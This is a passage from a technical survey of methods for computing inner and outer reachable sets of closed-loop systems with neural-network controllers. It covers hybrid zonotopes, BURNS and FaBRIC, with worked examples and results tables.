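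Goldsztejn and Jaulin, in *Inner Approximation of the Range of Vector-Valued Functions*, treat the same class of maps without starting from a differential equation. They give a sufficient condition for one box to lie inside the image of another, and use it in an algorithm that repeatedly splits the domain. *General Inner Approximation of Vector-valued Functions* extends their work to maps with different numbers of inputs and outputs, if the rank of the Jacobian is known on the whole domain. This extension could suit a question about two coordinates of a closed loop with many uncertain initial values.

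The enlarged B usually contains points that are not on the edge of the reachable set. An example is the ring between the circles of radius 1 and 2, reached from a rectangle of starts (r, θ). The map has no singular points, but the sides of the rectangle at θ = 0 and at a full turn land on the same segment across the ring. The boundary argument correctly excludes the hole, which contains no reached states. It also excludes the segment, even though the map reaches points on both sides of it.

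In *Boundary approach to characterize the inner and outer approximation of the image of a disk*, Godard, Jaulin and Massé call such pieces fake boundaries and introduce chains of boxes to detect and remove them. In *Inner and outer approximation of the image of a set*, they enclose the edge of the image accurately by covering it with parallelepipeds.

With a ReLU network, the Jacobian does not exist at states where a neuron switches on or off. Adding the images of those states to B keeps the argument valid, but each switching surface may add another false boundary through the reachable set. If the controller makes the map singular throughout X₀, B covers the entire reachable set, so no inner set remains.

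### Invertible and open networks

Liang, Ren and colleagues (2023) search for singular points in *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives*. They study networks without a plant and use the boundary to tighten outer sets. For one network with two inputs, they divide the input square into 40,000 small boxes and use interval arithmetic to bound the determinant of the Jacobian on each. The determinant cannot be zero on 31,473 of the boxes. They remove these, except the ones that touch the edge of the square, which leaves 9,071 boxes. They observe that the edge of the output set must lie in the image of the remaining boxes. An outer enclosure of that image is the B that an inner computation needs, but they don't go on to compute an inner set.

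When the determinant is nonzero on the whole input set, only the edge of that set needs to be analyzed. For another small network, proving safety took 10,000 boxes when the entire input set was used, but only 400 pieces when just the edge was used. The determinant test requires smooth activation functions, so it can't be used with ReLU.

Their soundness theorem assumes that the safe set is simply connected, meaning that every closed curve in it can shrink to a point without leaving the set. This assumption is enough in the plane but too weak in three dimensions, where a hollow ball is simply connected but can contain the surface of a solid ball without containing its middle. The theorem still holds for convex safe sets, such as the boxes in their experiments.

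They also prove a result for *open maps*, which send open sets to open sets. An open map never sends an interior point of the initial set to the edge of the output set, though it may send edge points to the interior. A network is an open map if no layer is wider than the one before it, every weight matrix has full rank, and the activation functions are continuous and strictly monotonic. Checking these conditions takes much less computation than bounding determinants, but many controllers fail the first one. The cruise controller's network, for example, goes from five inputs to a layer of 20 neurons.

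Neither result carries over from the network to the closed loop. For example, the network −2 tanh(x) is invertible and meets the conditions for an open map. But the plant adds the old state to the network's output, and the resulting map, x − 2 tanh(x), sends some different states to the same next state.

The results can still apply if one treats the whole loop as a single network. One period of a loop of the form x + T·h(x) has the same structure as a layer of an invertible residual network, one of the types Liang and colleagues cover. Fifty periods then correspond to fifty identical layers, each of which is invertible when TL < 1.

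Their experiment closest to a closed loop is a controlled cart-pole with 12 variables, modelled in continuous time as a neural ordinary differential equation. Analysing the whole initial set failed to prove safety, but following its edge proved it in about 7,400 seconds. The result is an outer bound, and the continuous model avoids the folds that sampling can cause.

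## ReLU controllers with linear plants: computing the set exactly

ReLU networks are difficult for RINO and boundary methods because their slopes jump wherever a neuron switches on or off. With a linear plant, however, this switching makes it possible to compute the reachable set exactly. Each ReLU neuron either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged, so for any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is an affine function. The states that produce the pattern form a polytope, which a linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu maps to another polytope. There are finitely many patterns, so the reachable set after one control period is a finite union of polytopes. The same argument applies to each of these polytopes in the next period.

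An exact reachable set is both an inner and an outer approximation. Folding and flattening, which make other inner approximations fail, are not a problem here. For example, the V-shaped reachable set from the section on sampling has zero area, but it can still be represented exactly as the union of two line segments.

A continuous-time linear plant also qualifies if the controller samples the state periodically and holds its output constant between samples. The state at the end of each period is then a linear function of the held input and the state at the start. This gives the exact reachable set at the sampling times, but not between them.

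### One step with one neuron

Take a vehicle with position p, velocity v and acceleration u, which stays constant for one second:

p⁺ = p + v + 0.5u,  v⁺ = v + u.

Let the network be u = −ReLU(p), so it brakes only when p is positive, and let the starts be −1 ≤ p ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 1. There are two cases:

- If p ≤ 0, the neuron is off and (p, v) goes to (p + v, v). This half of the starts fills the parallelogram with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1).
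- If p ≥ 0, the neuron is on and (p, v) goes to (0.5p + v, v − p). This half fills the parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (0.5, −1), (1.5, 0) and (1, 1).

The two parallelograms share the edge from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and together they are the exact reachable set, with an area of 2.5. The set has a dent at the origin, so its convex hull is larger, with an area of 3. The hull contains the state (0, −0.5), which the loop can't reach in one period from these initial states.

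The backward set can be computed just as directly. Suppose the target is −0.5 ≤ p ≤ 0.5 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 0.5. A starting state with p ≤ 0 reaches the target if (p + v, v) lies in it, and one with p ≥ 0 reaches it if (0.5p + v, v − p) does. Together, these starting states form a pentagon with corners (−0.5, 0), (0, 0), (⅓, ⅓), (0, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5).

In the second period, the line p = 0 can cut each piece again. A loop with N neurons can produce up to 2ᴺᵏ pieces after k periods, although many activation patterns never occur.

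Xiangru Xu's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison developed most of the methods below. In *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu store the pieces as a list of *constrained zonotopes*, which are zonotopes whose coefficients must also satisfy some linear equations. Any bounded convex polytope has this form. For five steps of the vehicle above with a trained network, their exact computation took 1.2 seconds. The outer method ReachLP took 0.03 seconds, but its error at the last step was 330 on Zhang and Xu's measure of excess size relative to the exact set. Splitting the initial set lowered that error to 19 and raised the time to 0.9 seconds. But the exact list can grow exponentially with both the number of neurons and the number of steps.

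### Hybrid zonotopes

A *hybrid zonotope* replaces the list with a single formula. It is a constrained zonotope in which some coefficients can take only the values −1 and 1:

Z = { c + Gα + Hs : −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1, sⱼ = −1 or 1, Aα + Bs = b }.

Here c is the centre, the columns of G and H are generators, and A, B and b define the equations. Each sⱼ takes one of two values. Fixing all m of them gives one constrained zonotope, possibly empty, so the whole set is a union of up to 2ᵐ polytopes.

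One switch is enough for a ReLU neuron. Suppose its input z lies between −1 and 3, as in the first section's example, and write y for its output. The encoding of Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, then becomes

z = 1.5 − 0.5α₁ − 1.5α₂ − 0.5s,  y = 1.5 − 1.5α₂,

with α₁ + α₃ + s = 1 and α₂ + α₄ − s = 1.

When s = 1, the second equation forces α₂ and α₄ to be 1, so y is 0 and z ranges from −1 to 0 as α₁ varies. When s = −1, the first equation forces α₁ and α₃ to be 1, so y equals z and both range from 0 to 3. Together, these two segments are exactly the graph of the neuron.

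To encode a whole network, Zhang and colleagues copy this formula once per neuron and add equations that link each layer's inputs to the previous layer's outputs. The result is the network's graph, the set of all pairs (x, u) with u = π(x) and x in a chosen region. A network with N neurons adds 4N continuous coefficients, N switches and 3N equations to the description of that region.

An earlier version by Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, was also exact, but its number of switches could grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, independently found a linear-size encoding with the same three counts. They use it to compute forward reachable sets and point out that the network's graph doesn't have to change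 when the input set does.

### The backward set in closed form

Given the graph and a target T, the one-step backward set is

{ x : (x, u) is in the graph and Ax + Bu is in T }.

Zhang and colleagues write this set as a hybrid zonotope without solving any optimisation problem. They put the coefficients of the graph and those of T side by side, keep all the equations of both, and add one equation per state variable to make Ax + Bu equal to a point of T. They then keep only the rows of the generators that describe x. A state satisfies the resulting formula exactly when the loop takes it into T. Using the resulting set as the next target gives the two-step set, and repeating this gives the sets for more steps.

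Zhang and colleagues tested this on the vehicle above and on a ground robot that moves in the plane. Both networks have hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons and imitate a model predictive controller, which plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at each step. Each command must stay between −1 and 1, and clipping it to that range takes two more ReLU neurons. The table gives the results for five steps.

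| | Vehicle | Ground robot |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 |
| Neurons, including clipping | 17 | 19 |
| Continuous coefficients in the last set | 352 | 404 |
| Switches in the last set | 85 | 95 |
| Equations in the last set | 265 | 305 |
| Seconds to build all five sets | 0.045 | 0.012 |
| Seconds to check safety | 0.64 | 0.75 |

In the vehicle example, the target is an unsafe region, and the exact sets prove that no trajectory from the initial set enters it within five steps. Two earlier outer methods took 1.2 and 11.7 seconds to build their backward sets, and both raised a false alarm. The times are only roughly comparable because the exact method ran in MATLAB and the others in Python.

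### Where the cost goes

The formula for the vehicle's last set grows by only 17 switches per step, but its 85 switches have nearly 4 × 10²⁵ settings. Writing the formula down takes little computation because it doesn't require working out which settings are possible. To check safety, a solver has to search for a setting that puts some initial state in the backward set. This is a *mixed-integer linear program*, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the worst case the search takes exponential time, as one would expect from Sälzer and Lange's hardness result. Their certificate for a "yes" lists which linear piece each neuron uses, which is the same as a setting of the switches.

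If the solver finds a solution, the coefficients also give an initial state that leads to the unsafe region. But such solvers normally use floating-point arithmetic with small tolerances, so a result that depends on a tiny margin needs a separate check.

With an exact forward set, a solver can check that every start reaches a goal box by finding the largest and smallest value of each coordinate over the set, which takes two mixed-integer programs per state variable. Checking that the loop reaches every state in a region K is harder, because each point of K must have some valid setting of the switches. This is the "for all … there exists …" form again, and a single mixed-integer program doesn't settle it. A partial check is easier. Any fixed setting of the switches that satisfies the equations gives a convex polytope of reached states, so if K fits inside that polytope, the loop reaches all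 of K.

Letting every switch take any value from −1 to 1 avoids the search. For a single neuron this gives back the triangle from the first section, and for a loop it gives an outer set that a linear program can handle. This set is not always the tightest convex outer set, although Zhang and Xu, and also Zhang and colleagues, describe it that way. Suppose two identical neurons take the same input x between −1 and 1, and the network subtracts one output from the other. The true result is always 0, but the relaxed formula also allows 0.5, because it lets the two neurons have different outputs for the same x.

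### Tunable accuracy

In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems with Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency* (2024), Zhang, Zhang and Xu added two settings that make the formula smaller but the set looser.

The first setting, δ, controls how similar neurons must be for the program to merge them. At each layer, the program bounds every neuron's output over the current set of states and groups neurons whose output ranges fit inside a common interval of radius at most δ. It then removes the grouped neurons and adds the range of their combined effect to the next layer.

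The second setting, γ, controls which neurons lose their switch. A neuron whose input never changes sign on the current set doesn't need one. For the others, the program takes the input range's extent on each side of zero and replaces the switch with the triangle if the ratio of the shorter side to the longer is at most γ. Setting γ to 1 therefore removes every switch. For a range from −1 to 3 the ratio is ⅓, so the neuron keeps its switch when γ is 0.1 and loses it when γ is 0.5.

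The sets are exact when both settings are 0. Otherwise the method guarantees only outer approximations of the forward and backward sets, so a user who needs an inner approximation has to keep both settings at 0.

The example is again the ground robot, now with a network of 100 neurons. With both settings at 0, computing five forward sets took 47 seconds. With δ at 4% and 6% of the largest neuron range in each layer, the merged networks had between 1 and 13 neurons, but the computation took 63 and 70 seconds. Merging is meant to save time, but here it made the computation slower, possibly because finding the groups takes more time than the smaller networks save over five steps.

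The competition's cruise controller also has 100 neurons, but it runs for 50 periods, so an exact formula could need up to 5,000 switches. The term 0.0001v² in its plant also rules out an exact set of this kind.

### Nonlinear plants

A hybrid zonotope has flat faces, but a nonlinear plant generally maps a polytope to a curved set. Smooth activation functions such as tanh do the same inside the network. In *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu therefore enclose the graph of the plant, and that of a smooth network, in a union of polytopes. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

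The resulting backward set contains every state from which the enclosure allows at least one next state in the target, so it is an outer set. An inner set needs all the next states that the enclosure allows to lie in the target. Adding coefficients and equations to the formula can't express this condition, because membership in a hybrid zonotope only requires that suitable coefficients exist.

The example is a Duffing oscillator, whose equation contains a cubic term, with a ReLU network that has layers of 10 and 5 neurons. Piecewise linear bounds with ten breakpoints enclose the cubic term. Once the program has a backward set, it can enclose the plant again over a smaller box around that set and repeat the calculation. One repetition removed most of the avoidable error, and further repetitions had little effect.

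### Steering to a goal from an inner set

Zhang, Winn and colleagues, in *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability*, compute inner backward sets for nonlinear plants. They consider systems of the form

x⁺ = f(x) + Cπ(x) + Bu,

where f is smooth, π is a fixed ReLU network and C and B are matrices. The network can be an existing controller or a learned correction to the plant model. In their example it is the controller, and u is an extra input added to its command. A state belongs to the backward set if some permitted choice of u takes it to the target, whereas in the previous examples the network alone set the input. Permitting only u = 0 would give the inner set for the network alone.

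For each piece of the target, the method does the following:

1. It computes an outer backward set, draws a box around it and linearises f at the centre of the box.
2. It bounds the linearisation error in each coordinate over the whole box.
3. It shrinks the target by that bound on every side.
4. It computes exactly which states in the box the linearised system can bring into the shrunken target with a permitted u.

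If the linearised system lands in the shrunken target, the true system lands within the error bound of that point, and so inside the original target. The forward method of Wetzlinger and colleagues also subtracts an error set, but it needs a fixed-point theorem to show that each state is reachable from some initial state. Here the initial state is given, so the theorem is unnecessary.

In the example, a car moves 0.1 units per step in the direction of its heading θ, so its horizontal position changes by 0.1 cos θ. If θ stays within d radians of the centre of the box, linearising this term causes an error of at most 0.05d². With d = 0.2, the horizontal target [0.95, 1.05] shrinks only to [0.952, 1.048], but with d = 1 it shrinks to a single point. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the outer set to keep the box small.

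They store the sets as lists of constrained zonotopes, because most switch settings in a single hybrid zonotope would be impossible. The car's network has two layers of five neurons, so it has at most 1,024 activation patterns, but each step can split every piece again. To limit the number of pieces, they suggest keeping only a well-spread sample. The result is still an inner approximation, because every state in the remaining pieces can reach the target.

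The list also provides the control sequence. For each new piece, the program records its "parent", the piece of the previous set that it leads to. A car that starts in one of the K-step pieces has to enter that piece's parent, then the parent's parent, and so on until it reaches the target after K steps. At each step the current state is known, so f(x) and π(x) are fixed and entering the next piece is a linear condition on u. The program finds the smallest u that satisfies this condition by solving a convex problem, which is guaranteed to have a solution by the way the inner sets were built. Optimising all K inputs together may reduce the control effort, but that problem is generally not convex when f is nonlinear.

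In the car example, u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Zhang and colleagues sampled starting states from the three-step inner set, and every simulated run reached the target with the computed inputs. They also report a ten-step run that misses the target with u = 0 and reaches it with the computed inputs. But the printed numbers for this run can't all be right, because the car starts at a horizontal position of −0.95 and can travel at most 1 unit in ten steps, while the target begins at 0.95. The starting position or the step length is probably a misprint.

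## BURNS: states that are certain to reach a goal

The car in the last example had an extra input that could correct its course. Without such an input, a state belongs to the backward set only if the network's own commands take it to the goal. As in the tanh loop, an outer bound is enough to certify an inner approximation of this set, but we still need to find a large set that can be certified this way. Everett and colleagues gave a method for linear plants in 2021, and the BURNS algorithm handles nonlinear ones.

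### Affine bounds and a linear plant

The method of Everett and colleagues looks for states that a plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu + c brings into a target box in one step:

1. Ignoring the network, it computes a box that contains every state from which *some* permitted command leads to the target. This takes two linear programs per state variable.
2. Over that box, it bounds the network between two affine functions, lo(x) ≤ π(x) ≤ hi(x).
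3. It keeps the states from which *every* command between lo(x) and hi(x) leads to the target.

The third step needs only linear inequalities. Suppose there is one state variable, a larger command raises it, and it has to land between a and b. The conditions are

a ≤ Ax + B·lo(x) + c and Ax + B·hi(x) + c ≤ b.

If a larger command lowers the variable, lo and hi swap. With several state variables, each adds a similar pair of inequalities, and the states that satisfy all of them form a polytope. The network's command always lies between the two bounds, so every state in the polytope reaches the target.

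This polytope can easily be empty, as it is for the earlier loop x⁺ = x − 2 tanh(x) with permitted commands from −2 to 2 and the target [−0.5, 0.5]. From every state in [−2.5, 2.5], some permitted command leads to the target. Over that interval, the tightest pair of parallel lines around the network's output is 1.06 apart. From any state, the relaxed loop can therefore land anywhere in an interval 1.06 wide, which doesn't fit inside the target of width 1. The method finds no states, although the real loop takes about four fifths of [−2.5, 2.5] into the target.

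Everett and colleagues therefore cut the box into a grid of cells and relax the network separately on each one. With four equal cells, the lines in the example are at most 0.27 apart. The method then finds the intervals [−2.465, −1.279], [−0.668, 0.668] and [1.279, 2.465], which together make up 91% of the true backward set. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables: with ten cells per axis, two variables need 100 cells and six need a million.

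The union of these polytopes becomes the target for the next step back. Everett and colleagues prove that their formula is sound for one step into a box. Each further step must target boxes or polytopes *inside* the union, because a box drawn around it may contain states that miss the goal. In the example, such a box would contain 0.9, which the loop sends to −0.533.

### From a robust image to a ball of states

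In *BURNS*, Sidrane and Tumova (2026) borrow an idea from research on image classifiers. To test how robust a classifier is, researchers can take a picture it labels "cat" and look for the smallest change that produces another label. Every picture that differs from the original by less than that also gets the label "cat". These pictures form a ball around the original, and the ball is an inner approximation of the set of all pictures with that label.

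BURNS does the same with states. It picks a state that reaches the goal in t steps, finds the nearest state that might not, and keeps the open ball around the first state that extends to the second. It then repeats this with other centres and takes the union of the balls.

On the tanh loop with the target [−0.5, 0.5], the state 1.5 goes to −0.310, so it can serve as a centre. The states around 1.5 also go to the target, up to boundaries at 1.104 and 2.472. The nearer boundary is 0.396 away, so the ball is [1.104, 1.896]. A centre at 1.788 would give a ball that covers this whole piece of the backward set, while one at 1.15 would give a radius of only 0.046.

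This calculation uses the exact loop. With a relaxed loop, the search may find a false exit from the target closer to the centre, which makes the ball smaller but still valid.

### The search as a mixed-integer program

BURNS writes the search for the nearest exit as a mixed-integer linear program. It minimises ε subject to three conditions:

- x lies within distance ε of the centre,
- the relaxed loop can take x to a state z in t steps,
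- z is not in the interior of the goal.

ReLU networks need no relaxation here. Suppose a neuron's input z₁ lies between −1 and 3, and let y be its output. With a variable s that can be only 0 or 1, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z₁, y ≤ 3s, y ≤ z₁ + 1 − s.

When s = 0, y is 0 and z₁ cannot be positive. When s = 1, y equals z₁. The hybrid zonotopes in the previous section also use one switch per neuron. Sidrane and Tumova restrict BURNS to networks with piecewise linear activations, so it would need a further relaxation to handle the tanh network.

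The plant does need a relaxation, so BURNS breaks the plant's equation into simple functions, such as sines and cosines, and encloses each between piecewise linear upper and lower bounds. Using more linear pieces makes the bounds tighter but the program larger.

The condition that z lies outside the goal is not convex, because the goal is a polytope and z can lie beyond any of its sides. If the goal is the set of states with aᵢz ≤ bᵢ for every i, z lies outside its interior when at least one difference aᵢz − bᵢ is zero or positive. BURNS therefore requires the largest difference to be at least zero and uses one switch per side to choose which difference is the largest.

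If distance is measured as the largest difference in any coordinate, the balls are squares or cubes and the constraints stay linear. Euclidean distance also works, but it turns the problem into a mixed-integer convex program.

BURNS looks for centres by going through an evenly spread, deterministic sequence of points. It simulates the loop from each point for t steps and keeps the point if the run ends in the goal. It ignores the existing balls, so a new ball may mostly cover states that the union already contains.

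For each number of steps t, BURNS chains together t copies of the relaxed loop and uses the original goal as the target, rather than the balls from t − 1 steps. States that those balls miss can therefore still appear in the sets for t steps or more, much as RINO can find a nonempty set at a later time after finding an empty one. But the program for t steps has about t times as many variables as the program for one step.

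### Why every state in a ball arrives

Let ε* be the smallest distance that satisfies the three conditions. Suppose some state x lies closer to the centre than ε*, and the true loop takes x outside the interior of the goal. The relaxed loop allows every run of the true loop, so x would satisfy the conditions at a distance smaller than ε*. This contradicts the choice of ε*, so every state closer than ε* ends up in the goal. A state at distance exactly ε* is the limit of closer ones, so it also ends up in the goal if the loop is continuous and the goal includes its boundary.

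This argument holds for any number of steps, because a chain of relaxed steps allows every chain of true steps. If several sets each lie inside the backward set, so does their union.

Sidrane and Tumova also show that, for the exact loop, the ball touches the edge of the backward set, so no larger ball with the same centre fits. A rare exception occurs when a run touches the edge of the goal without crossing it, because the program treats this as an exit. With a relaxed plant, the ball is the largest only for the relaxed loop.

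The proof requires *every* run of the relaxed loop from a state in the ball to reach the goal. Akinwande and colleagues call a set a "must" set if every run from each of its states has to reach the goal, and a "may" set if at least one run from each state has to. A may set of the relaxed loop would not be an inner approximation. For the target [0.55, 0.65], it would include −1, because the relaxed tanh loop can step from there to 0.6. The real loop doesn't reach this target from any start in [−1, 1].

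Soundness can also be lost because solvers for mixed-integer programs often stop before they have proved that their best solution is optimal. Since BURNS minimises ε, the best solution found so far may give a radius that is too large. The solver's proven lower bound is the safe value to use for the radius.

BURNS relaxes the plant and bounds the network over a region that Sidrane and Tumova choose from simulations and adjust if it turns out not to contain the backward sets. If the constraints confine runs to that region, the solver cannot find a run that leaves it. A forward outer set from each ball could rule out such runs. This check is easier than proving that runs reach the goal, because the outer set only has to stay within the region.

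### Testing whether the balls cover the starts

Under a goal-reaching requirement, every starting state in X₀ must reach the goal within k steps. Different states may arrive at different times, so the union can include the balls for every number of steps from 1 to k. The requirement holds if this union contains X₀.

For this test, BURNS looks for a point that lies in X₀ and outside every ball. Checking the corners of X₀ is not enough, because a union of balls can have gaps in the middle. The balls are square, so a point is outside one if it is beyond at least one of its sides, which makes the search another mixed-integer program. With n state variables, k steps and m balls per step, the program has 2n·k·m switches. If it has no solution, every start in X₀ reaches the goal.

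The constraints treat the edge of a ball as outside it. If two squares only share an edge, the solver can return a point on that edge, even though it belongs to both. The balls therefore have to overlap wherever they meet inside X₀.

An uncovered point does not by itself disprove the requirement, because the balls may not cover every state that reaches the goal. The user can check the point by simulating the system from it. If the run does not enter the goal within k steps, the requirement fails. If it does, the point can become the centre of another ball.

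### A robot with seven steps to reach its goal

Sidrane and Tumova tested BURNS on one problem, adapted from Rober and colleagues, in which a robot moves in the plane. The state is the robot's position. Once a second, a ReLU network with three layers of 10 neurons takes the position as input and outputs a heading θ, and the robot moves a fixed distance v in that direction. As first printed, the equations give the new position as v cos θ and v sin θ, omitting the old position. This must be a misprint, because such a robot would always land on a circle around the origin.

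The goal is the rectangle [4, 6] × [6, 7], and the horizon is seven steps. At the seventh step, the network alone can require up to 210 switches. Sidrane and Tumova ran the algorithm with 5, 15 and 25 balls per step. They used 10,000 random states per step to estimate how much of the true backward set the balls cover.

| Steps before the goal | 5 balls | 15 balls | 25 balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 85% | 96% |
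| 2 | 15% | 89% | 93% |
| 3 | 67% | 81% | 90% |
| 4 | 23% | 75% | 81% |
| 5 | 32% | 84% | 85% |
| 6 | 28% | 68% | 80% |
| 7 | 34% | 64% | 80% |
| All steps together | 59% | 88% | 94% |
| Total minutes | 3.1 | 8.5 | 13.2 |

With five balls, coverage depends heavily on where the centres happen to fall. It drops to 15% at the second step and rises to 67% at the third. With 25 balls, it declines fairly steadily from 96% to 80%.

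Sidrane and Tumova think this decline probably comes from relaxation errors that accumulate over the steps. But they set the relative error tolerance for the plant to one in a million, and their encoding of the network is exact, so the shape of the backward sets seems a more likely cause. As the sets become longer or more curved, the same number of squares fits them less well. At the seventh step, going from 15 to 25 squares raised coverage from 64% to 80%, which suggests that much of the area was missing because there were too few squares.

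The computation took about 5 seconds per ball on average, but the seventh step took around half the total time or more. Sidrane and Tumova identify this growth as the main limitation. They suggest a mixed approach that doesn't always chain every step back to the original goal. One version would restart from a union of balls after a few steps. This would keep each program small, but every ball in the new target would add constraints, and states that lead to gaps between the balls would be left out.

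BURNS then tested two boxes of starting positions. The first, [−1.5, −1] × [4.1, 4.6], passed with 15 and 25 balls per step but not with five. This proves that the robot reaches the goal within seven steps from every position in that box. The second, [−2.25, −1.75] × [3.5, 4], did not pass with any of these numbers of balls. The robot may miss the goal from some positions in this box, or the balls may simply not cover the whole box. Simulating the robot from a few positions in the box could reveal a failure, if there is one.

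Each of these tests took less than 0.1 seconds. The balls depend on the goal and the controller but not on X₀, so a user who wants to compare many possible sets of starting states can compute the balls once, which takes minutes, and reuse them for every set. A forward method has to start again for each set.

The evidence for BURNS on its own is still limited to one robot with two state variables, and covering a set with cubes becomes much harder in higher dimensions. A set that is long in one direction and narrow in the others needs many cubes, because the narrow directions limit the size of each cube. Rescaling the coordinates helps only if the set is aligned with the axes.

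### Preimages of a network without a plant

A *preimage* is the set of inputs for which a network's output lies in a chosen set. PREMAP, a method from 2025, computes inner approximations of preimages for a network alone, as unions of polytopes. It uses affine bounds on the network and splits the inputs where those bounds are too loose. Everett and colleagues do something similar within one control period.

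A preimage under the controller alone does not determine which states the closed loop takes to the target, because the right command depends on the state. For x⁺ = x + u and the target [−0.5, 0.5], the command must lie between −1.5 and −0.5 when x = 1, and between 0.5 and 1.5 when x = −1, so no fixed set of commands is right for both states. Finding the states that reach the target requires the target's preimage under the whole map from x to x⁺.

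If the plant is linear, this map is also a ReLU network. A pair of ReLU neurons can pass each state variable forward unchanged, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and the last layer can compute Ax + Bu + c. A preimage tool for ReLU networks could then analyze the closed loop directly, with k periods forming one network about k times as deep. The tool's bounds would usually loosen with depth, so it would have to split the inputs more often.

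A ReLU network cannot represent a nonlinear plant exactly. A tool could approximate the plant with a network, but the preimage would then be an inner approximation only for the approximate plant. To guarantee the result for the real plant, the tool would also have to account for the approximation error at every step, as BURNS does with its upper and lower bounds.

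## FaBRIC: guessing a set and then certifying it

BURNS proves its result as it searches, because it makes each ball only as large as the solver can guarantee. Another approach is to guess a set by any method and then check that every state in it reaches the target. Akinwande and colleagues took this approach in March 2026 with FaBRIC (Forward and Backward Reachability Integration for Certification), which handles nonlinear plants with ReLU controllers and disturbances.

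### States that must arrive and states that may

FaBRIC works in discrete time. From a state x, the next state is

x⁺ = x + δ·(f(x) + π(x) + w),

where δ is the length of a time step, f describes the plant, and the disturbance w can take any value in a given set. One start can therefore lead to many end states. The must set from the previous section here contains the states that reach the target under every permitted disturbance, and the may set contains those that reach it under at least one.

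Adding a disturbance w between −0.1 and 0.1 to the tanh loop gives x⁺ = x − 2 tanh(x) + w. Suppose the target is [−0.5, 0.5]. Without the disturbance, the starting states in [−1, 1] that reach the target in one step are those in [−0.668, 0.668]. With it, only those in [−0.460, 0.460] reach the target for every value of w, because their undisturbed next states lie within ±0.4. Every starting state in [−1, 1] reaches the target for at least one value of w, since all the undisturbed next states lie within ±0.6.

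A proof that the loop reaches a goal needs an inner approximation of the must set. A safety proof needs an outer approximation of the may set, because one bad disturbance can cause a collision. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, the team's outline from January (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026), defined only must sets and used them for both proofs. Using must sets does not guarantee safety when there are disturbances, although the outline's calculation already enclosed the may set.

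The experiments hardly test the distinction, because the attitude system has no disturbance and the unicycle's disturbance can change its speed by at most 0.00002 per step.

### Finding where to look

FaBRIC first computes an outer backward set. Like Rober and colleagues, it finds the smallest and largest values of each state variable among the states that the relaxed loop can bring into the target. This takes two mixed-integer linear programs per variable and gives a box that contains the may set, and therefore the must set.

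The relaxation of the plant comes from *Verifying Nonlinear Neural Feedback Systems using Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2026). The method picks a grid of points, gives each function in the plant a lower and an upper value at every point, and fills the space between neighbouring points with flat-sided pieces. For x² on [0, 2] with grid points 0, 1 and 2, the upper values can be 0, 1 and 4, and the lower values can be 0.25 less. The curve then lies between the broken line joining the upper values and the one joining the lower values. With only the end points 0 and 2, the lower values would have to be 1 less than the upper values.

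The program's first bound on the states is the system's whole operating domain, and a relaxation over such a large region is loose. The program therefore relaxes the loop again over the box it has just found, computes a new box, and repeats both steps until the box stops shrinking much. This extends a scheme that other researchers devised for linear plants to nonlinear ones.

On the attitude system, the method of Rober and colleagues produced a box that filled 63% of the operating domain. FaBRIC's box was about 15 times smaller before refinement and almost 3,000 times smaller afterward. These boxes are backward sets of an unsafe region, but the same calculation works for a goal.

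### Three ways to propose a box

The inner set will be a box inside the outer one. FaBRIC accepts a candidate only if a forward outer set computed from it lies entirely in the target. The undisturbed tanh loop with the target [−0.5, 0.5] can illustrate its three ways to find candidates. The true backward set for this loop consists of three intervals, [−2.472, −1.104], [−0.668, 0.668] and [1.104, 2.472]. Relaxing the loop over the domain [−6, 6] with a single pair of parallel lines gives the outer set [−2.72, 2.72].

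SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre until the candidate passes the test. It can shrink each coordinate by a different factor, but the centre stays fixed, so SHARP would find nothing if the centre missed the target. On the tanh loop it could find at most [−0.668, 0.668], about a quarter of the outer set's width.

Each factor that SHARP tries needs its own forward computation. Akinwande and colleagues choose the factors with a method based on golden-section search because they expect it to need fewer tests than repeated halving. But for a single factor and a yes-or-no test, halving narrows the range to 1% of its original width in seven tests, while golden-section search takes ten.

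CRISP samples points evenly from the outer box, computes where each one goes, and keeps those that reach the target. It then searches for the largest box inside the convex hull of the successful samples. If the true backward set is convex, the hull lies inside it, so every such box is valid and can fail the test only because the forward bound is loose. If the set has gaps, the hull covers them. On the tanh loop, the hull would run from about −2.47 to 2.47 and include states such as 0.9 that miss the target.

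CLEAN instead uses the failed samples and looks for the largest box that contains none of them. On the tanh loop it could find one of the outer pieces, which are slightly longer than the middle one. But the box grows until it reaches a failed sample, which usually lies a little outside the true set, so the candidate tends to be slightly too large. CLEAN also takes more computation than CRISP's convex problem, because each failed sample must lie beyond at least one side of the box and a solver has to choose which. With one binary variable per side for each failed sample, a thousand failed samples in six dimensions would need 12,000 variables.

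For both CRISP and CLEAN, "largest" means the largest sum of widths, because maximising the volume takes more computation. The two criteria can select very different boxes. In the triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1), the upright box with the largest sum of widths is the bottom edge, which has no area. The box with the largest area is 1.5 wide and 0.5 high.

### The step that carries the proof

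If a candidate from CRISP or CLEAN fails the test, the program uses it as the new outer box, draws new samples inside it and tries again, up to ten times. Before running the test, which is computationally heavy, the program can also shrink a candidate until no sample inside it fails. If no candidate passes, the program returns the empty set.

The proof depends only on the forward test. The samples only guide the search, as does the outer backward set when the aim is an inner set. If an error made the outer box too small, the program might overlook good candidates, but any box that passed the forward test would still be valid.

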